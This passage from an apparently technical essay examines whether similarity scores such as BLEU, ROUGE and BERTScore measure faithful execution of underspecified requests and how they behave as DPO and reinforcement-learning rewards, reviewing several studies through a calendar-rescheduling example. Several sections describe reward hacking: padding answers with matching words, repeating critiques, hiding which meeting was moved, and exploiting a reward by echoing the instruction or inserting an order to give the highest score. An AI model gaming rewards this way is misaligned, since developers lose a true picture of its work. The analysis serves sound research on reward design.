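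Correct edits can get a low Diff-BLEU, so a score below 0.2 doesn't mean that the models got over 80% of the edits wrong. Many edits are only a word or two long and contain no 4-grams, which can lower their BLEU unless the scorer smooths the counts. A model can also make a valid edit in different words from the reference. If it changes "2 pm" to "16:00" and the reference says "4 pm", it has done what the user asked but shares no words with the reference.

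Underspecified instructions make this last problem worse. Suppose the user asks only for the meeting to be "later" and would accept any time from 4 to 5 pm. The reference has to name one time, say 4 pm. A model that writes 4:30 gets a Diff-ROUGE-L of 0, the same as a model that returns the invitation unchanged, although only the first result would satisfy the user. Ordinary ROUGE-1 doesn't distinguish them either, giving both 0.92. Removing the unchanged words focuses the score on the part that the instruction left open, but only the reading used in the reference gets credit.

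## Whether a higher similarity score shows more faithful execution

Suppose a developer trains the calendar assistant with DPO, and its average BERTScore against a set of reference texts rises from 0.83 to 0.89. The developer would like to conclude that the assistant now does what users mean more often. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The reference text expresses what this user meant.
2. Other outputs that the user would accept would also score well.
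3. The score rose because of the parts of the text that carry the intent, and not because of length, style or format.
4. The rise came from the preference training, and not just from exposure to texts like the references.

If only the fourth premise is false, the assistant may well have become more faithful, but ordinary fine-tuning could have achieved the same.

### Three studies that compare scores before and after DPO

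Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to turn nurses' notes on heart failure patients in intensive care into clear professional documentation. The notes are informal and full of abbreviations. The researchers collected three versions of 7,070 notes: the original, one from GPT and one from Mistral before the training. From these they built 21,210 preference pairs, ranking GPT's version best and the original worst. They also used GPT's versions, which they say experts verified, as the reference texts.

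In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to answer questions from people who care for relatives with dementia. For DPO, a language model wrote a good and a bad answer to each of 1,000 questions. The test used 500 other questions, whose reference answers also came from language models.

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on 11,000 general preference pairs. They then asked it 100 questions from WebGPT, a dataset with two scored answers to each question, and used the higher-scored answer as the reference.

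| Task | Score | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes | BLEU | 0.173 | 0.318 |
| Nursing notes | ROUGE-1 | 0.735 | 0.762 |
| Nursing notes | BERTScore | 0.828 | 0.891 |
| Caregivers' questions (Llama-3.1-8B) | Cosine, first embedding model | 0.793 | 0.834 |
| Caregivers' questions (Llama-3.1-8B) | Cosine, second embedding model | 0.798 | 0.847 |
| Chatbot | ROUGE-1 | 0.304 | 0.228 |
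| Chatbot | Cosine | 0.960 | 0.960 |

The nursing study's abstract reports the rise in BLEU as an 84% improvement. The other two models in the caregiving study also improved. That study's text reports average gains of about 10% and 8% on the two cosine similarity scores, but the figures in its table give gains of about 7% and 6%.

None of these studies was designed to test underspecified requests. The nursing prompt lists six requirements, such as writing out non-medical abbreviations but keeping standard medical ones, and the original note supplies the facts. The caregivers ask general questions, such as how to disclose a diagnosis compassionately, and none has an unstated preference that would change the right answer. Most of the WebGPT questions have one correct answer.

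Yu and colleagues also tried some conversational prompts, including one that asked for advice for someone learning to code. Good advice depends on what the person wants to build and already knows, which the prompt didn't include. The researchers preferred the trained model's answer because it was more detailed, but they had no particular learner whose goals they could check it against.

Even if the gains are real, they come from tasks where the model had to infer little beyond what the user said.

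### Whose intent the reference records

The first premise is fairly safe for the nursing notes, because a competent person could write a good reference from the prompt and the original note without asking anyone what they meant. The main doubt is about quality. Fan and colleagues describe the GPT versions as expert-verified, but they state in their limitations section that no human expert validated the preference pairs.

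A person writing a reference for the Dana request would have to guess which meeting the user meant. Suppose 60% of users mean Tuesday's meeting and the rest mean Thursday's, but every reference moves Tuesday's. Before training, the assistant moves Tuesday's meeting 60% of the time and Thursday's 40% of the time, regardless of who is asking. After training, it moves Tuesday's 93% of the time. Its agreement with the reference therefore rises from 60% to 93%, while the share of outputs that move the meeting the user meant rises only from 52% to 59%.

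If instead 60% of users had meant Thursday, this second share would have fallen from 48% to 41%, but the similarity score would still have risen just as much. The developer couldn't distinguish the two cases without finding out what each user wanted. CollabLLM's BLEU scores avoid this problem because the reference was the article the simulated user had in mind.

### Acceptable outputs with low scores

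STILTS is a command-line program for handling large tables of astronomical data. In *STILTS-NLI*, Shaw, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models, without DPO, to turn plain-language requests into STILTS commands. On 622 held-out requests, the average cosine similarity between the model's command and the reference command was 0.91 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.89 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

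Some of the requests don't name a file or a column. The researchers note that the model then usually fills in reasonable names that differ from the reference's. The reference had to use some name too, so the output loses points for a choice the user left open.

A correct command can score lower than one with a real mistake. Suppose the user asks to convert a catalogue from FITS to CSV, and the reference is `tcopy in=input.fits out=output.csv`. GPT-5 answered this request with `tcopy in=catalog.fits out=catalog.csv ofmt=csv`, which does the same job with different file names. If the scorer splits the commands at spaces, they share only `tcopy`, and ROUGE-1 is 2/7, or about 0.29. The command `tcopy in=input.fits out=output.fits` scores 0.67, although it doesn't convert anything to CSV.

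A developer can't fix this by ignoring file names, because they matter when the user supplies them. In another test, the printed request asks for a new column in `input.fits`, but the STILTS-NLI command reads from `catalogue_input.fits`. The researchers marked the command as correct, although it would fail if that file didn't exist. Whether a file name is a harmless guess or a mistake depends on the request, and the similarity score is calculated without the request.

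An output can also match its reference exactly and still not work. Some commands in the dataset give the search radius as an expression such as 20/60, which STILTS doesn't calculate. Shaw and colleagues kept these commands and warn users to correct the number by hand.

The STILTS-NLI paper says its cosine similarity score measures how well the model reproduces the kind of text it trained on, not whether the command does the right thing. To test the latter, the researchers tried four new requests, checked the syntax of each command and judged whether it would complete the task. STILTS-NLI passed all four, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed three and GPT-5 passed two. Four requests are far too few to rank the models, but this kind of check is more relevant to faithful execution than the similarity score is.

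### What made the score go up

An example in the nursing study shows how a note can become more similar to the reference and still contain factual errors. The original note records three reductions in a patient's ventilator settings: PEEP (the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out) to 7.5, the share of oxygen to 50%, and the inspiratory pressure to 22.

According to the DPO model's note, the inspiratory pressure went "from 12 to 7.5" and the oxygen from 60% to 50%. The model also invented a starting value for a third setting. The note omits PEEP and gives an inspiratory pressure about a third of what it should be. The untrained model also mislabelled two of the figures, but it invented no starting values.

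Counting shared words in the printed notes gives a ROUGE-1 of about 0.82 for the DPO model and 0.71 for the untrained one. Much of the difference comes from the first sentence, about suctioning the patient's secretions. The DPO model wrote it exactly as in the reference, while the untrained model rephrased it.

This is one note, and the average result was better. Clinical experts gave 100 notes from each model scores out of 100. After DPO, average accuracy rose from 65.2 to 79.6 and completeness from 62.8 to 77.3. Based on these ratings, DPO probably made the notes more faithful. With only the BLEU scores, one couldn't rule out that most of the gain came from sentences like the first one.

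The size of the BLEU gain is also odd. The untrained model's notes already contained about two thirds of the two-word sequences in the references, so if they had been about as long as the references, their BLEU would normally have been far above 0.17. Many of the notes may have been much longer, since extra text lowers BLEU but not ROUGE, which the study defines as recall. DPO could then have nearly doubled BLEU largely by shortening the notes. Some of the extra text was invented, including an MRI scan that isn't in the original note, so removing it would be an improvement. But removing useful details that weren't in the reference would have raised BLEU just as much.

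In the caregiving study, length and style were part of the training. The instructions for the chosen answers asked for simple terms, a friendly tone, no prescribing and 100 tokens, while those for the rejected answers asked for complex terms, a rude tone, prescriptions and 200 tokens. If the reference answers are also short and friendly, which seems likely, a model that learns only to be short and friendly will produce answers more similar to them.

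Two other measures give some evidence that the content improved as well. Llama's score rose from 0.730 to 0.782 with a judge model told to consider only factual correctness, and from 0.801 to 0.844 with a separate classifier that checks whether the reference supports the answer. Both use the same references as the cosines but depend less on tone. Umucu and colleagues could test how much of the cosine gain was due to style by training another model on pairs that give the same advice in different tones and lengths, and measuring how far its cosine rises.

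The chatbot study shows the opposite problem, an improvement that the scores didn't reflect. One question asks which government department the Met Office, Britain's weather service, joined in July 2011. The untrained model gave the year the service began and described what it does, but didn't name a department. The trained model named the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills. Only the second reply answers the question, yet the average cosine over all the questions was the same for both models, and the trained model's ROUGE was lower. Yu and colleagues also missed the difference and called both answers accurate.

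The trained model may still have become worse on other questions. Its precision and recall both fell, so a change in length doesn't fully explain the lower ROUGE. Training was also unstable. The DPO loss, which in theory starts at about 0.69, once jumped to over 33.

### When content and similarity moved in opposite directions

The most direct test of BERTScore comes from a different task. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a short text from the hidden state of its last token. The source text is both the reference and exactly what the output should express, so the first premise holds by design.

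For each text, the model wrote eight reconstructions. A score then picked a good one and a bad one as a preference pair, and the researchers ran DPO on the pairs. They repeated this with different scores:

- *BERTScore* between the reconstruction and the source.
- *Gist*: a second model answers a question about the main point of the text using only the reconstruction, and a judge grades the answer against the source.
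- *Detail*: the same procedure with a question that is usually about a specific fact.

The table shows the results on 1,560 new texts, with all scores between 0 and 1.

| Training | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| DPO on BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| DPO on gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| DPO on detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

DPO on BERTScore slightly lowered both measures of content, but these drops are too small to mean much. When the researchers repeated their main experiment with five random seeds, the gains in gist and detail had standard deviations of about 0.01. BERTScore didn't rise in this run, so the run doesn't show what happens to content when training raises BERTScore.

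In the other two runs, training on gist or detail improved both measures of content by a lot, but BERTScore fell. A developer who chose among these four models by BERTScore would have rejected the two that preserved the most content.

The same model, Qwen3-32B, provided the gist and detail scores for both training and testing, so the trained model could have learned to suit that judge. This probably doesn't fully explain the higher scores, since Qwen3-32B's grades correlated at 0.88 with GPT-4.1-mini's. The reconstructions may also have become longer, as they did in the study's other experiments. In one case, one round of DPO raised the average length from 27 to 43 words. Longer texts give the second model more material to answer from, and they tend to lower BERTScore's precision.

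Zhao and colleagues also found that *Anchor F1*, the overlap in names and numbers between the reconstruction and the source, fell from 0.232 to 0.201 after DPO on gist. For the Dana request, a loss like this could matter more than a better gist, because the day and the time are the kind of details that Anchor F1 measures.

Reconstructing a text is also very different from following an instruction, because there is no user whose wishes the model has to infer. The experiment shows that BERTScore can fall while the output preserves more of the content, even when the reference is certainly right, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with real requests.

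### Preference training or exposure to similar texts

The same study includes a good test of the fourth premise. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on only the chosen texts from the preference pairs in their main experiment, which combined gist, detail and Anchor F1.

| Training | Gist | Detail | Anchor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen texts | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.245 |
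| DPO on the pairs | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

Fine-tuning barely improved gist and detail, so nearly all of DPO's gain came from comparing good reconstructions with bad ones. By contrast, fine-tuning raised Anchor F1, while DPO lowered it slightly. Of the three measures, Anchor F1 is the most like a text similarity score, since it counts exact matches with the source. Exposure to good examples may therefore be enough to raise word overlap, without any preferences.

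The nursing study has no such comparison. GPT produced both the chosen responses and the references, so a model that learned only to write like GPT would score higher. The study does include a model given ordinary fine-tuning on only 500 examples, but Fan and colleagues compare it with DPO only on perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is. In their limitations section, they also mention a supervised phase with about 7,000 examples, which they leave out of their description of the method. If the DPO model went through this phase and the baseline didn't, some of the 84% is due to fine-tuning.

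It's also unclear whether the model had already seen the test references. The 7,070 notes in the training pairs are 80% of the full set of 8,838, which suggests the researchers kept the other 20% for testing. But the results table gives averages over "all notes".

Umucu and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning and report that the fine-tuned models scored higher than the base models but lower than the DPO models. They leave out the numbers, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from DPO. STILTS-NLI reached 0.91 without preference training, though its paper doesn't give the score before fine-tuning.

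### Where similarity scores agree with people

In some conditions, similarity scores work much better than these problems suggest. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people write a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers. The people judging the answers therefore knew what the prompts meant, which is rare in preference data.

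BLEU with five model-written references matched the user's preference 74.2% of the time. Two reward models matched it 76.7% and 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the better one), and always choosing the longer answer matched it 65.1% of the time. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when each had a single reference.

The references have to be good, though. With one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement was over 72%. With one from a half-billion-parameter model, it was 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers. BLEU did poorly in mathematics and reasoning, where two correct answers can look quite different.

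Chang and colleagues also used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks, all scored by a judge model, from 34.3 to 44.6. The average reached 45.9 with a reward model, 40.0 with fine-tuning on the references and 35.3 with random rewards. So for this model, training to raise BLEU improved the answers, and did so more than fine-tuning on the references. With Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on the references did slightly better than training with BLEU.

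Two of the researchers then compared 120 answers from the BLEU-trained Qwen model with those from the version trained with a reward model. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. This is decent evidence that the two methods are about equally good, though co-authors are not ideal judges, and these two agreed only moderately with each other.

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows which tasks suit similarity scores. Four annotators compared the two answers in each of 1,752 pairs without seeing the reference answers, which other people had written. The table shows the percentage of the time each method agreed with the majority of these annotators. The last column gives how often an annotator agreed with the others.

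| Task | Random choice | Shorter answer | ROUGE | Embedding similarity | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 41.1 | 65.6 | 70.3 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Fact checking | 45.3 | 57.8 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Rewriting | 47.3 | 45.5 | 70.4 | 64.8 | 69.9 |
| Questions without a text | 49.5 | 61.6 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 59.5 |
| Brainstorming | 46.3 | 43.8 | 52.4 | 48.4 | 62.6 |

For fact checking, rewriting and questions about a supplied text, the better of the two scores agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. In these tasks, the prompt or the facts largely determine a good answer. In brainstorming, embedding similarity agrees with people barely more often than chance. One brainstorming prompt asks what to look for when buying a car, and a good answer depends on the buyer's budget and needs, which the reference can't reflect.

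The nursing study's task is suitable by this measure because its model rewrites notes. The caregivers' questions are more like the questions that came without a text, where picking the shorter answer did slightly better than either similarity score.

Lyu and colleagues also found that ROUGE and embedding similarity matched human judgments more often when a model had written the references. They attributed this to style, because models' texts resemble each other more than they resemble human writing. All of BLEUBERI's references in the Chatbot Arena test came from models, so some of its 74.2% agreement may reflect a shared style that users liked.

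More importantly for underspecified requests, high average agreement doesn't show that the scores can distinguish one reading from another. Two answers in Chatbot Arena often differ in accuracy, format and detail, and a good reference helps to identify the better one, but the two replies in the Dana pair differ only in the day.

Adding references doesn't solve this. Suppose five references come from a model that moves Tuesday's meeting 93% of the time. All five will then name Tuesday about 70% of the time (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70), leaving no reference that matches what a user who meant Thursday wanted. If the developer includes references for each day, both replies can score 1, because BLEU credits any sequence of words that appears in at least one reference. Extra references help when they express the user's intended outcome in different words, but if they describe different outcomes, BLEU no longer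 favours the right one.

### When the inference holds

A higher similarity score is good evidence of better execution only if the reference is based on something other than a guess, such as the source text in the nursing study. For an underspecified request, the reference should come from the user's own hidden specification. If the user means Thursday's meeting, for example, the output should be compared with a text that moves Thursday's meeting.

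The score should also rank a correct paraphrase above near copies with one wrong detail, as in the earlier test. When several outcomes are acceptable, such as any time from 4 to 5 pm, the references need to cover all of them and no others.

The developer should compare only outputs that have about the same length and format before and after training. To attribute a higher similarity score to the preferences, the developer also has to fine-tune a copy of the starting model on the chosen responses alone and show that its score rises clearly less than the DPO model's.

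The Dana request could meet these conditions if the assistant wrote every change in the same fixed form as the hidden specification, such as "Tuesday 14:00 to Tuesday 16:00, no email". Paraphrasing would then no longer lower the score, and a higher score would mostly mean more correct details. But a wrong day would still lower the score only slightly, so it would be better to count how many outputs match the specification exactly.

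## Similarity scores as a training signal

A similarity score's mistakes mislead a developer who only reports the score, but a model trained on labels from the score learns those mistakes. In the earlier comparison with a reference text, the incorrect sentence, about moving Thursday's meeting, had a ROUGE-1 of 0.92, while the correct one, "Tuesday meeting with Dana now starts at 4 pm", had 0.55. If a developer used ROUGE-1 to make a preference pair from these two sentences, the incorrect one would be the chosen response.

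Training can also magnify small differences in score. DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so a gap of 0.01 produces the same label as a gap of 0.9. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and usually divides by the standard deviation. With that division, if seven of eight responses score 0.92 and one scores 0.93, perhaps because of a single synonym, the update is the same as if the scores were 0 and 1.

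A model in training can also find outputs that score well for reasons nobody intended. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model trained to recognise emotions was rewarded for matching the words in a reference. It began to write long answers full of emotion words, because synonyms were not penalised and each extra word might match. The researchers had to add a length penalty. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded similarity to critiques that people had written. The model wrote far too many critiques when similarity was measured by recall, and eventually repeated the same one when it was measured by F1. The recall reward for listing several readings of a request could lead to similar padding. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that training on text metrics has also led models to write unnatural sentences that scored highly.

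This doesn't always happen. BLEU worked fairly well as a reward in BLEUBERI, and when Zhao and colleagues ran DPO on BERTScore alone, even BERTScore hardly changed. The outcome depends a lot on which two texts the score compares. A-IPO added its similarity term to preference labels from elsewhere, but in the three designs below, similarity helps determine the label or the reward.

### Guessing the instruction from the response

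Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, propose FLIP, which doesn't ask a judge model for a grade but works backwards from the response. A small language model sees only the response y and writes the instruction x′ that most plausibly produced it. The reward is the word overlap between x′ and the real instruction x, with the same F1 as in ROUGE-1:

r(x, y) = F1(x, x′)

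The scorer first removes capital letters, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". In a longer conversation, the small model also sees the earlier messages.

In principle, the reward should be an average over every instruction that could have led to the response y. FLIP uses only one instruction, assuming that a detailed response leaves little doubt about what the instruction was. Its reward is similar to MIPO's, which by Bayes's rule also rises with the probability of the prompt given the response.

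Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on RewardBench2, where a reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so random choice scores 25%. Using 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters, they compared FLIP with three ways of asking the same models to judge: rating each response, choosing from all four, and comparing pairs. The table gives average accuracy. Cases where a method gave no usable verdict count as errors, except in the "valid" columns, which leave them out.

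| Subset | Best judging method | FLIP | Best judging method, valid | FLIP, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 27.3 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 61.3 |
| Factuality | 20.0 | 27.9 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
| Precise instructions | 18.0 | 23.3 | 29.5 | 29.0 |
| Mathematics | 21.2 | 27.2 | 37.6 | 39.8 |

FLIP's result on Focus is impressive. This subset tests whether a reward model can recognise a good, on-topic answer, which suits FLIP because an off-topic answer suggests a different instruction. On the other subsets FLIP was close to random choice, and much of its lead came from the judges' unusable verdicts. The abstract reports an average improvement of 79.6%, but this is a relative gain over baselines that mostly scored below 25%.

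The advantage also shrinks with stronger models. On Focus, GPT-4.1 scored 75.0% with FLIP and 73.4% as an ordinary judge. A 0.6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human and model preferences scored 79.5% on Focus and 71.6% on mathematics, though under slightly more lenient scoring. Wang and colleagues recommend using such a model where a suitable one exists.

FLIP then served as the reward in GRPO, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through DPO. The training prompts were 12,000 real requests to ChatGPT. The model's average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 when a 1.7-billion-parameter model inferred the instructions, and to 64.9 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Using the same two models as ordinary judges gave 63.5 and 64.1. The largest difference was on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, where the smaller model gave 81.3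 with FLIP and 78.0 as a judge. With the larger model, the IFEval gap was only 0.4 points. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between training runs, but they all favour FLIP.

An obvious way to exploit FLIP is to repeat the instruction in the response. When Wang and colleagues altered one of the bad responses in RewardBench2 by adding a paraphrase of the instruction or an order to give the highest score, FLIP remained more accurate than the judges at every model size. After GRPO, the share of responses that repeated the whole prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and the share that paraphrased it hardly changed (34.3% to 35.3%).

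The researchers also tried rewarding direct overlap between instruction and response, without the inference step. Using this to choose the best of 16 answers lowered IFEval accuracy from 54.0% to 52.3%, while FLIP raised it to 62.5%. So most of FLIP's gain comes from inferring the instruction. These results are encouraging, but nobody trained a model specifically to fool FLIP, and the researchers leave defences against such attacks to future work.

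### Would FLIP favour the right meeting?

All of this concerns requests that state fairly well what the user wants. A good response to an underspecified request has to add something the user didn't state, and the instruction inferred from that response may include the addition. The table applies the F1 formula to the request "Push my meeting with Dana to later". The inferred instructions are guesses at what a small model might write. The last column compares them with a full statement of what the user wants, "Move my Tuesday meeting with Dana to 4 pm".

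| Response | Inferred instruction | F1 with the request | F1 with the full statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves Tuesday's meeting to 4 pm | "Move my Tuesday meeting with Dana to 4 pm" | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Moves Thursday's meeting to 4 pm | "Move my Thursday meeting with Dana to 4 pm" | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| "Your meeting with Dana is now later" | "Move my meeting with Dana to later" | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Asks which meeting | "Reschedule my meeting with Dana" | 0.67 | 0.57 |

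When the request is the target, the vague confirmation scores highest, and responses about the right and wrong meetings get the same reward. An assistant trained on this reward could learn to hide which meeting it moved.

The paper's appendix on similarity measures supports part of this prediction. FLIP's average accuracy across four models was 37.4% with word overlap, 36.1% with BERTScore and 27.7% with embedding similarity. Wang and colleagues suggest that word overlap does better partly because it penalises an inferred instruction that is related to the original but over-specified. They regard this as an advantage, since a response that goes beyond the request often includes things the user didn't want. That is reasonable when the user has stated everything that matters, but for the Dana request the same penalty applies to details that a helpful assistant has to supply.

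The penalty may be smaller in practice. FLIP's prompt tells the small model to be concise and not to overfit to the response's phrasing or examples, so the model might leave out "Tuesday" and "4 pm". A correct response also doesn't need a perfect reconstruction to outscore an incorrect one. One test prompt asked for 20 animated films from the 1990s in a set format. Given a correct list, the model inferred a request for popular films by Disney, Pixar or other studios, which added details and dropped the format. The correct list scored only 0.38, but a list with films from the wrong decade scored 0.19. Still, if the model leaves the day out of every inferred instruction, Tuesday and Thursday remain tied.

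Context could break the tie if, for example, the user had written on Monday, "I still have slides to finish for tomorrow." The user then wouldn't need to name the day to postpone Tuesday's meeting, but probably would to postpone Thursday's. A model that understood this would infer the short request from a response about Tuesday and "Push my Thursday meeting with Dana to later" from one about Thursday. The responses would get F1 scores of 1.00 and 0.93, so FLIP would favour the one about Tuesday. This requires a small model to reason well about what people leave unsaid, and the published tests don't show whether it can.

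A more dependable change is to compare the inferred instruction with the hidden specification, as in the table's last column. The right meeting then scores highest, but the wrong meeting still scores 0.89, higher than the harmless question.

### Scoring a response by what a critic finds missing

In *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026), a judge writes one or two sentences about what a response lacks. The response's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the criticism. If the judge finds nothing missing, the score is 1. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one for online DPO.

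The criticism's vector has one part parallel to the response's vector and one part perpendicular to it. Stranges and Yang treat the perpendicular part as the missing content, so a smaller angle between the two vectors should mean that less is missing.

But the angle mostly shows whether the two texts are about similar things. A criticism can list a serious omission in words close to the response, or a trivial one in quite different words. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a sea snake that can stay in fire. One response claims that the yellow-bellied sea snake can withstand brief exposure to fire thanks to its nervous system and skin secretions. The judge asks for more detail about these adaptations, and the response scores 8.78 on a scale from 1 to 10. The other response is just the name of a snake and scores 5.68. The first answer won with an invented explanation that the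 criticism repeated. (The judge's instructions tell it to assume that the answer is correct, which can't have helped.)

In another example, the judge criticises a response about plants for not discussing their ability to absorb carbon dioxide, although the response mentions it. A mistaken criticism like this probably raises the score, because it refers to something already in the response. In a third example, the entire criticism is the word "wim", which gave the response a score of 5.34 and made it the rejected one.

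Stranges and Yang emphasise that their scores rarely tie. The judge gave equal ratings to 42.8% of pairs when rating from 1 to 10, compared with 2.0% under the new method. Fewer ties mean fewer wasted comparisons, but they aren't evidence that the labels are better, because random numbers would rarely tie either.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with each kind of label and compared with the original model on 1,000 prompts. The trained model won 52.0% of the time with the new labels, 50.1% with numerical ratings and 49.9% with random labels. These differences weren't statistically significant, and none of the training methods improved the model on four standard benchmarks. The DPO loss fell about three times as much with the new labels as with numerical ratings, but only by 0.006 from a starting value of about 0.69. A lower loss means the model fitted the labels better, whether or not they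 were right.

The written criticism in such a method could capture wishes that the user didn't state. A user, or a simulated user with the hidden specification, might write that the assistant hasn't moved Thursday's meeting. An ordinary judge might at least notice that the response doesn't say whether Dana knows about the change. Developers can also read the criticisms to see how the judge interpreted the instruction, which they couldn't learn from a score alone.

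The cosine then loses most of this information. Suppose the user meant Thursday's meeting and the assistant replies, "Tuesday's meeting with Dana is now at 4 pm." An informed judge would write something like "The response does not move Thursday's meeting with Dana to 4 pm." The two sentences share most of their words, so their cosine is probably high. If the assistant had moved the right meeting but forgotten to notify anyone, the judge might write, "Nobody has let the other attendee know." That criticism shares fewer words with the response, so its cosine would probably be lower, and the response with the worse mistake could rank higher. It would be better to keep the criticisms and rank responses by how many of the user's requirements the criticisms list as missing.

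### Staying close to the user's own text

Similarity is more useful when the user wants most of something to stay the same. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, study models that fix a bug but also rewrite code that already worked. In one case, a function needed one line changed, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The result passed the same tests as the one-line repair.

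Few people who ask for a bug fix say they want the rest of their code left alone, but most would expect it. Explicitly asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced unnecessary edits by about a third across 50 model settings and raised the share of working repairs from 81.5% to 83.7%.

The researchers inserted bugs into working programs, so they knew the smallest repair. They measure distance as the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to turn one program into another, divided by the length of the longer program. The *excess distance* of a repair is

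e(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the program with the bug, M is the model's repair and G is the known small repair. When three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, their majority choice of the more faithful one matched the one with the lower excess distance 96.9% of the time, leaving out undecided cases.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in four ways. Supervised fine-tuning used the known repairs. For *rejection sampling*, the model wrote eight repairs per program, and fine-tuning used the three smallest that passed the tests. DPO used the smallest passing repair as the chosen response and the largest as the rejected one. Reinforcement learning gave each repair a reward of

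r(M) = 0.1 − e(M) if it passes the tests, and −0.2 if it fails

In the table, "in domain" means the kinds of bug used in training, and "out of domain" means 20 other kinds. Excess distance is measured only on the repairs that passed. The last column shows scores on a general programming test, on which the original model scored 32.6%.

| Method | In domain: passed | In domain: excess | Out of domain: passed | Out of domain: excess | General programming |
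|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning had the best distance scores in both settings, but it fixed fewer than half of the programs with unfamiliar bugs. DPO and reinforcement learning fixed about the same share of those, and reinforcement learning made much smaller unnecessary changes. It was also the only method that didn't make the model worse at general programming. The preference for smaller changes carried over to real bugs in Java, where reinforcement learning roughly halved the excess distance, from 0.114 to 0.060. This is weaker evidence because the model fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training.

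### Why the reward needs a check on the result

The user's buggy program, returned unchanged, has zero distance from C, so its excess distance is slightly negative. It would score higher than the correct repair if the reward depended only on distance, but it fails the tests and gets −0.2.

One result seems to contradict this. In a run that Zhu and colleagues label "edit only", the model still fixed 77.5% of the programs, compared with 78.2% for the full reward. They attribute this to the dataset, where the correct solution is also a small edit. But leaving the program unchanged would be an even smaller edit, so the formula doesn't explain why the model kept fixing bugs. Perhaps failed repairs still received −0.2 in this run, which would mean the reward did include a check, but Zhu and colleagues don't specify this.

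How the check enters training may matter too. Both repairs in each DPO pair passed the tests, so the label only marked which one was smaller. DPO's training data therefore had no repairs that were small because they left the bug in place, whereas reinforcement learning penalised such repairs. This might explain the results of a second experiment, in which every program had exactly one bug. DPO lowered the share of working repairs from 74.5% to 64.0%, while it was 75.3% after reinforcement learning. A developer could try adding pairs in which a working repair is preferred to a smaller one that fails.

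Training on the tests alone has the opposite problem. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for correct Python repairs. The share of correct repairs rose from 86.3% to 89.8%, but the share that were correct and changed no more lines than the reference repair fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. With a penalty for larger edits, the two shares reached 91.2% and 81.6%. The penalty applied only to correct repairs, and only when enough attempts at the same program had succeeded, so it did not discourage necessary edits.

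In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) multiply a similarity reward by a reward for code that builds and passes tests. This roughly halved the size of a 7-billion-parameter model's edits. The share of edits that passed rose on code written by four of the five models they tested, but not on code the model had written itself.

Multiplying the two rewards has an advantage over adding them because an output that scores 0 on the check gets 0 overall, however similar it is to the reference. In the earlier example, the Thursday sentence had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.92 and the correct paraphrase had 0.55. If a check gives the Thursday sentence 0 and the paraphrase 1, a sum that weights similarity at 0.8 and the check at 0.2 favours the wrong sentence by 0.74 to 0.64. Multiplying the scores gives the wrong sentence 0 and the paraphrase 0.55.

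### A reward that favours the intent

Tests work well for these bugs because they record what the program should do. A calendar assistant needs an equivalent check, and a loose one isn't enough. Suppose a calendar that fails the check earns a reward of 0, and one that passes earns 1 minus 0.1 for each detail that changed. The table compares this reward, under a loose check and a strict one, with a reward based only on distance from the original calendar. The loose check requires that some meeting with Dana now starts later. The strict check comes from the hidden specification and requires that Tuesday's meeting starts at 4 pm.

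| Result | Distance alone | Distance and loose check | Distance and strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday's meeting moves to 4 pm | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
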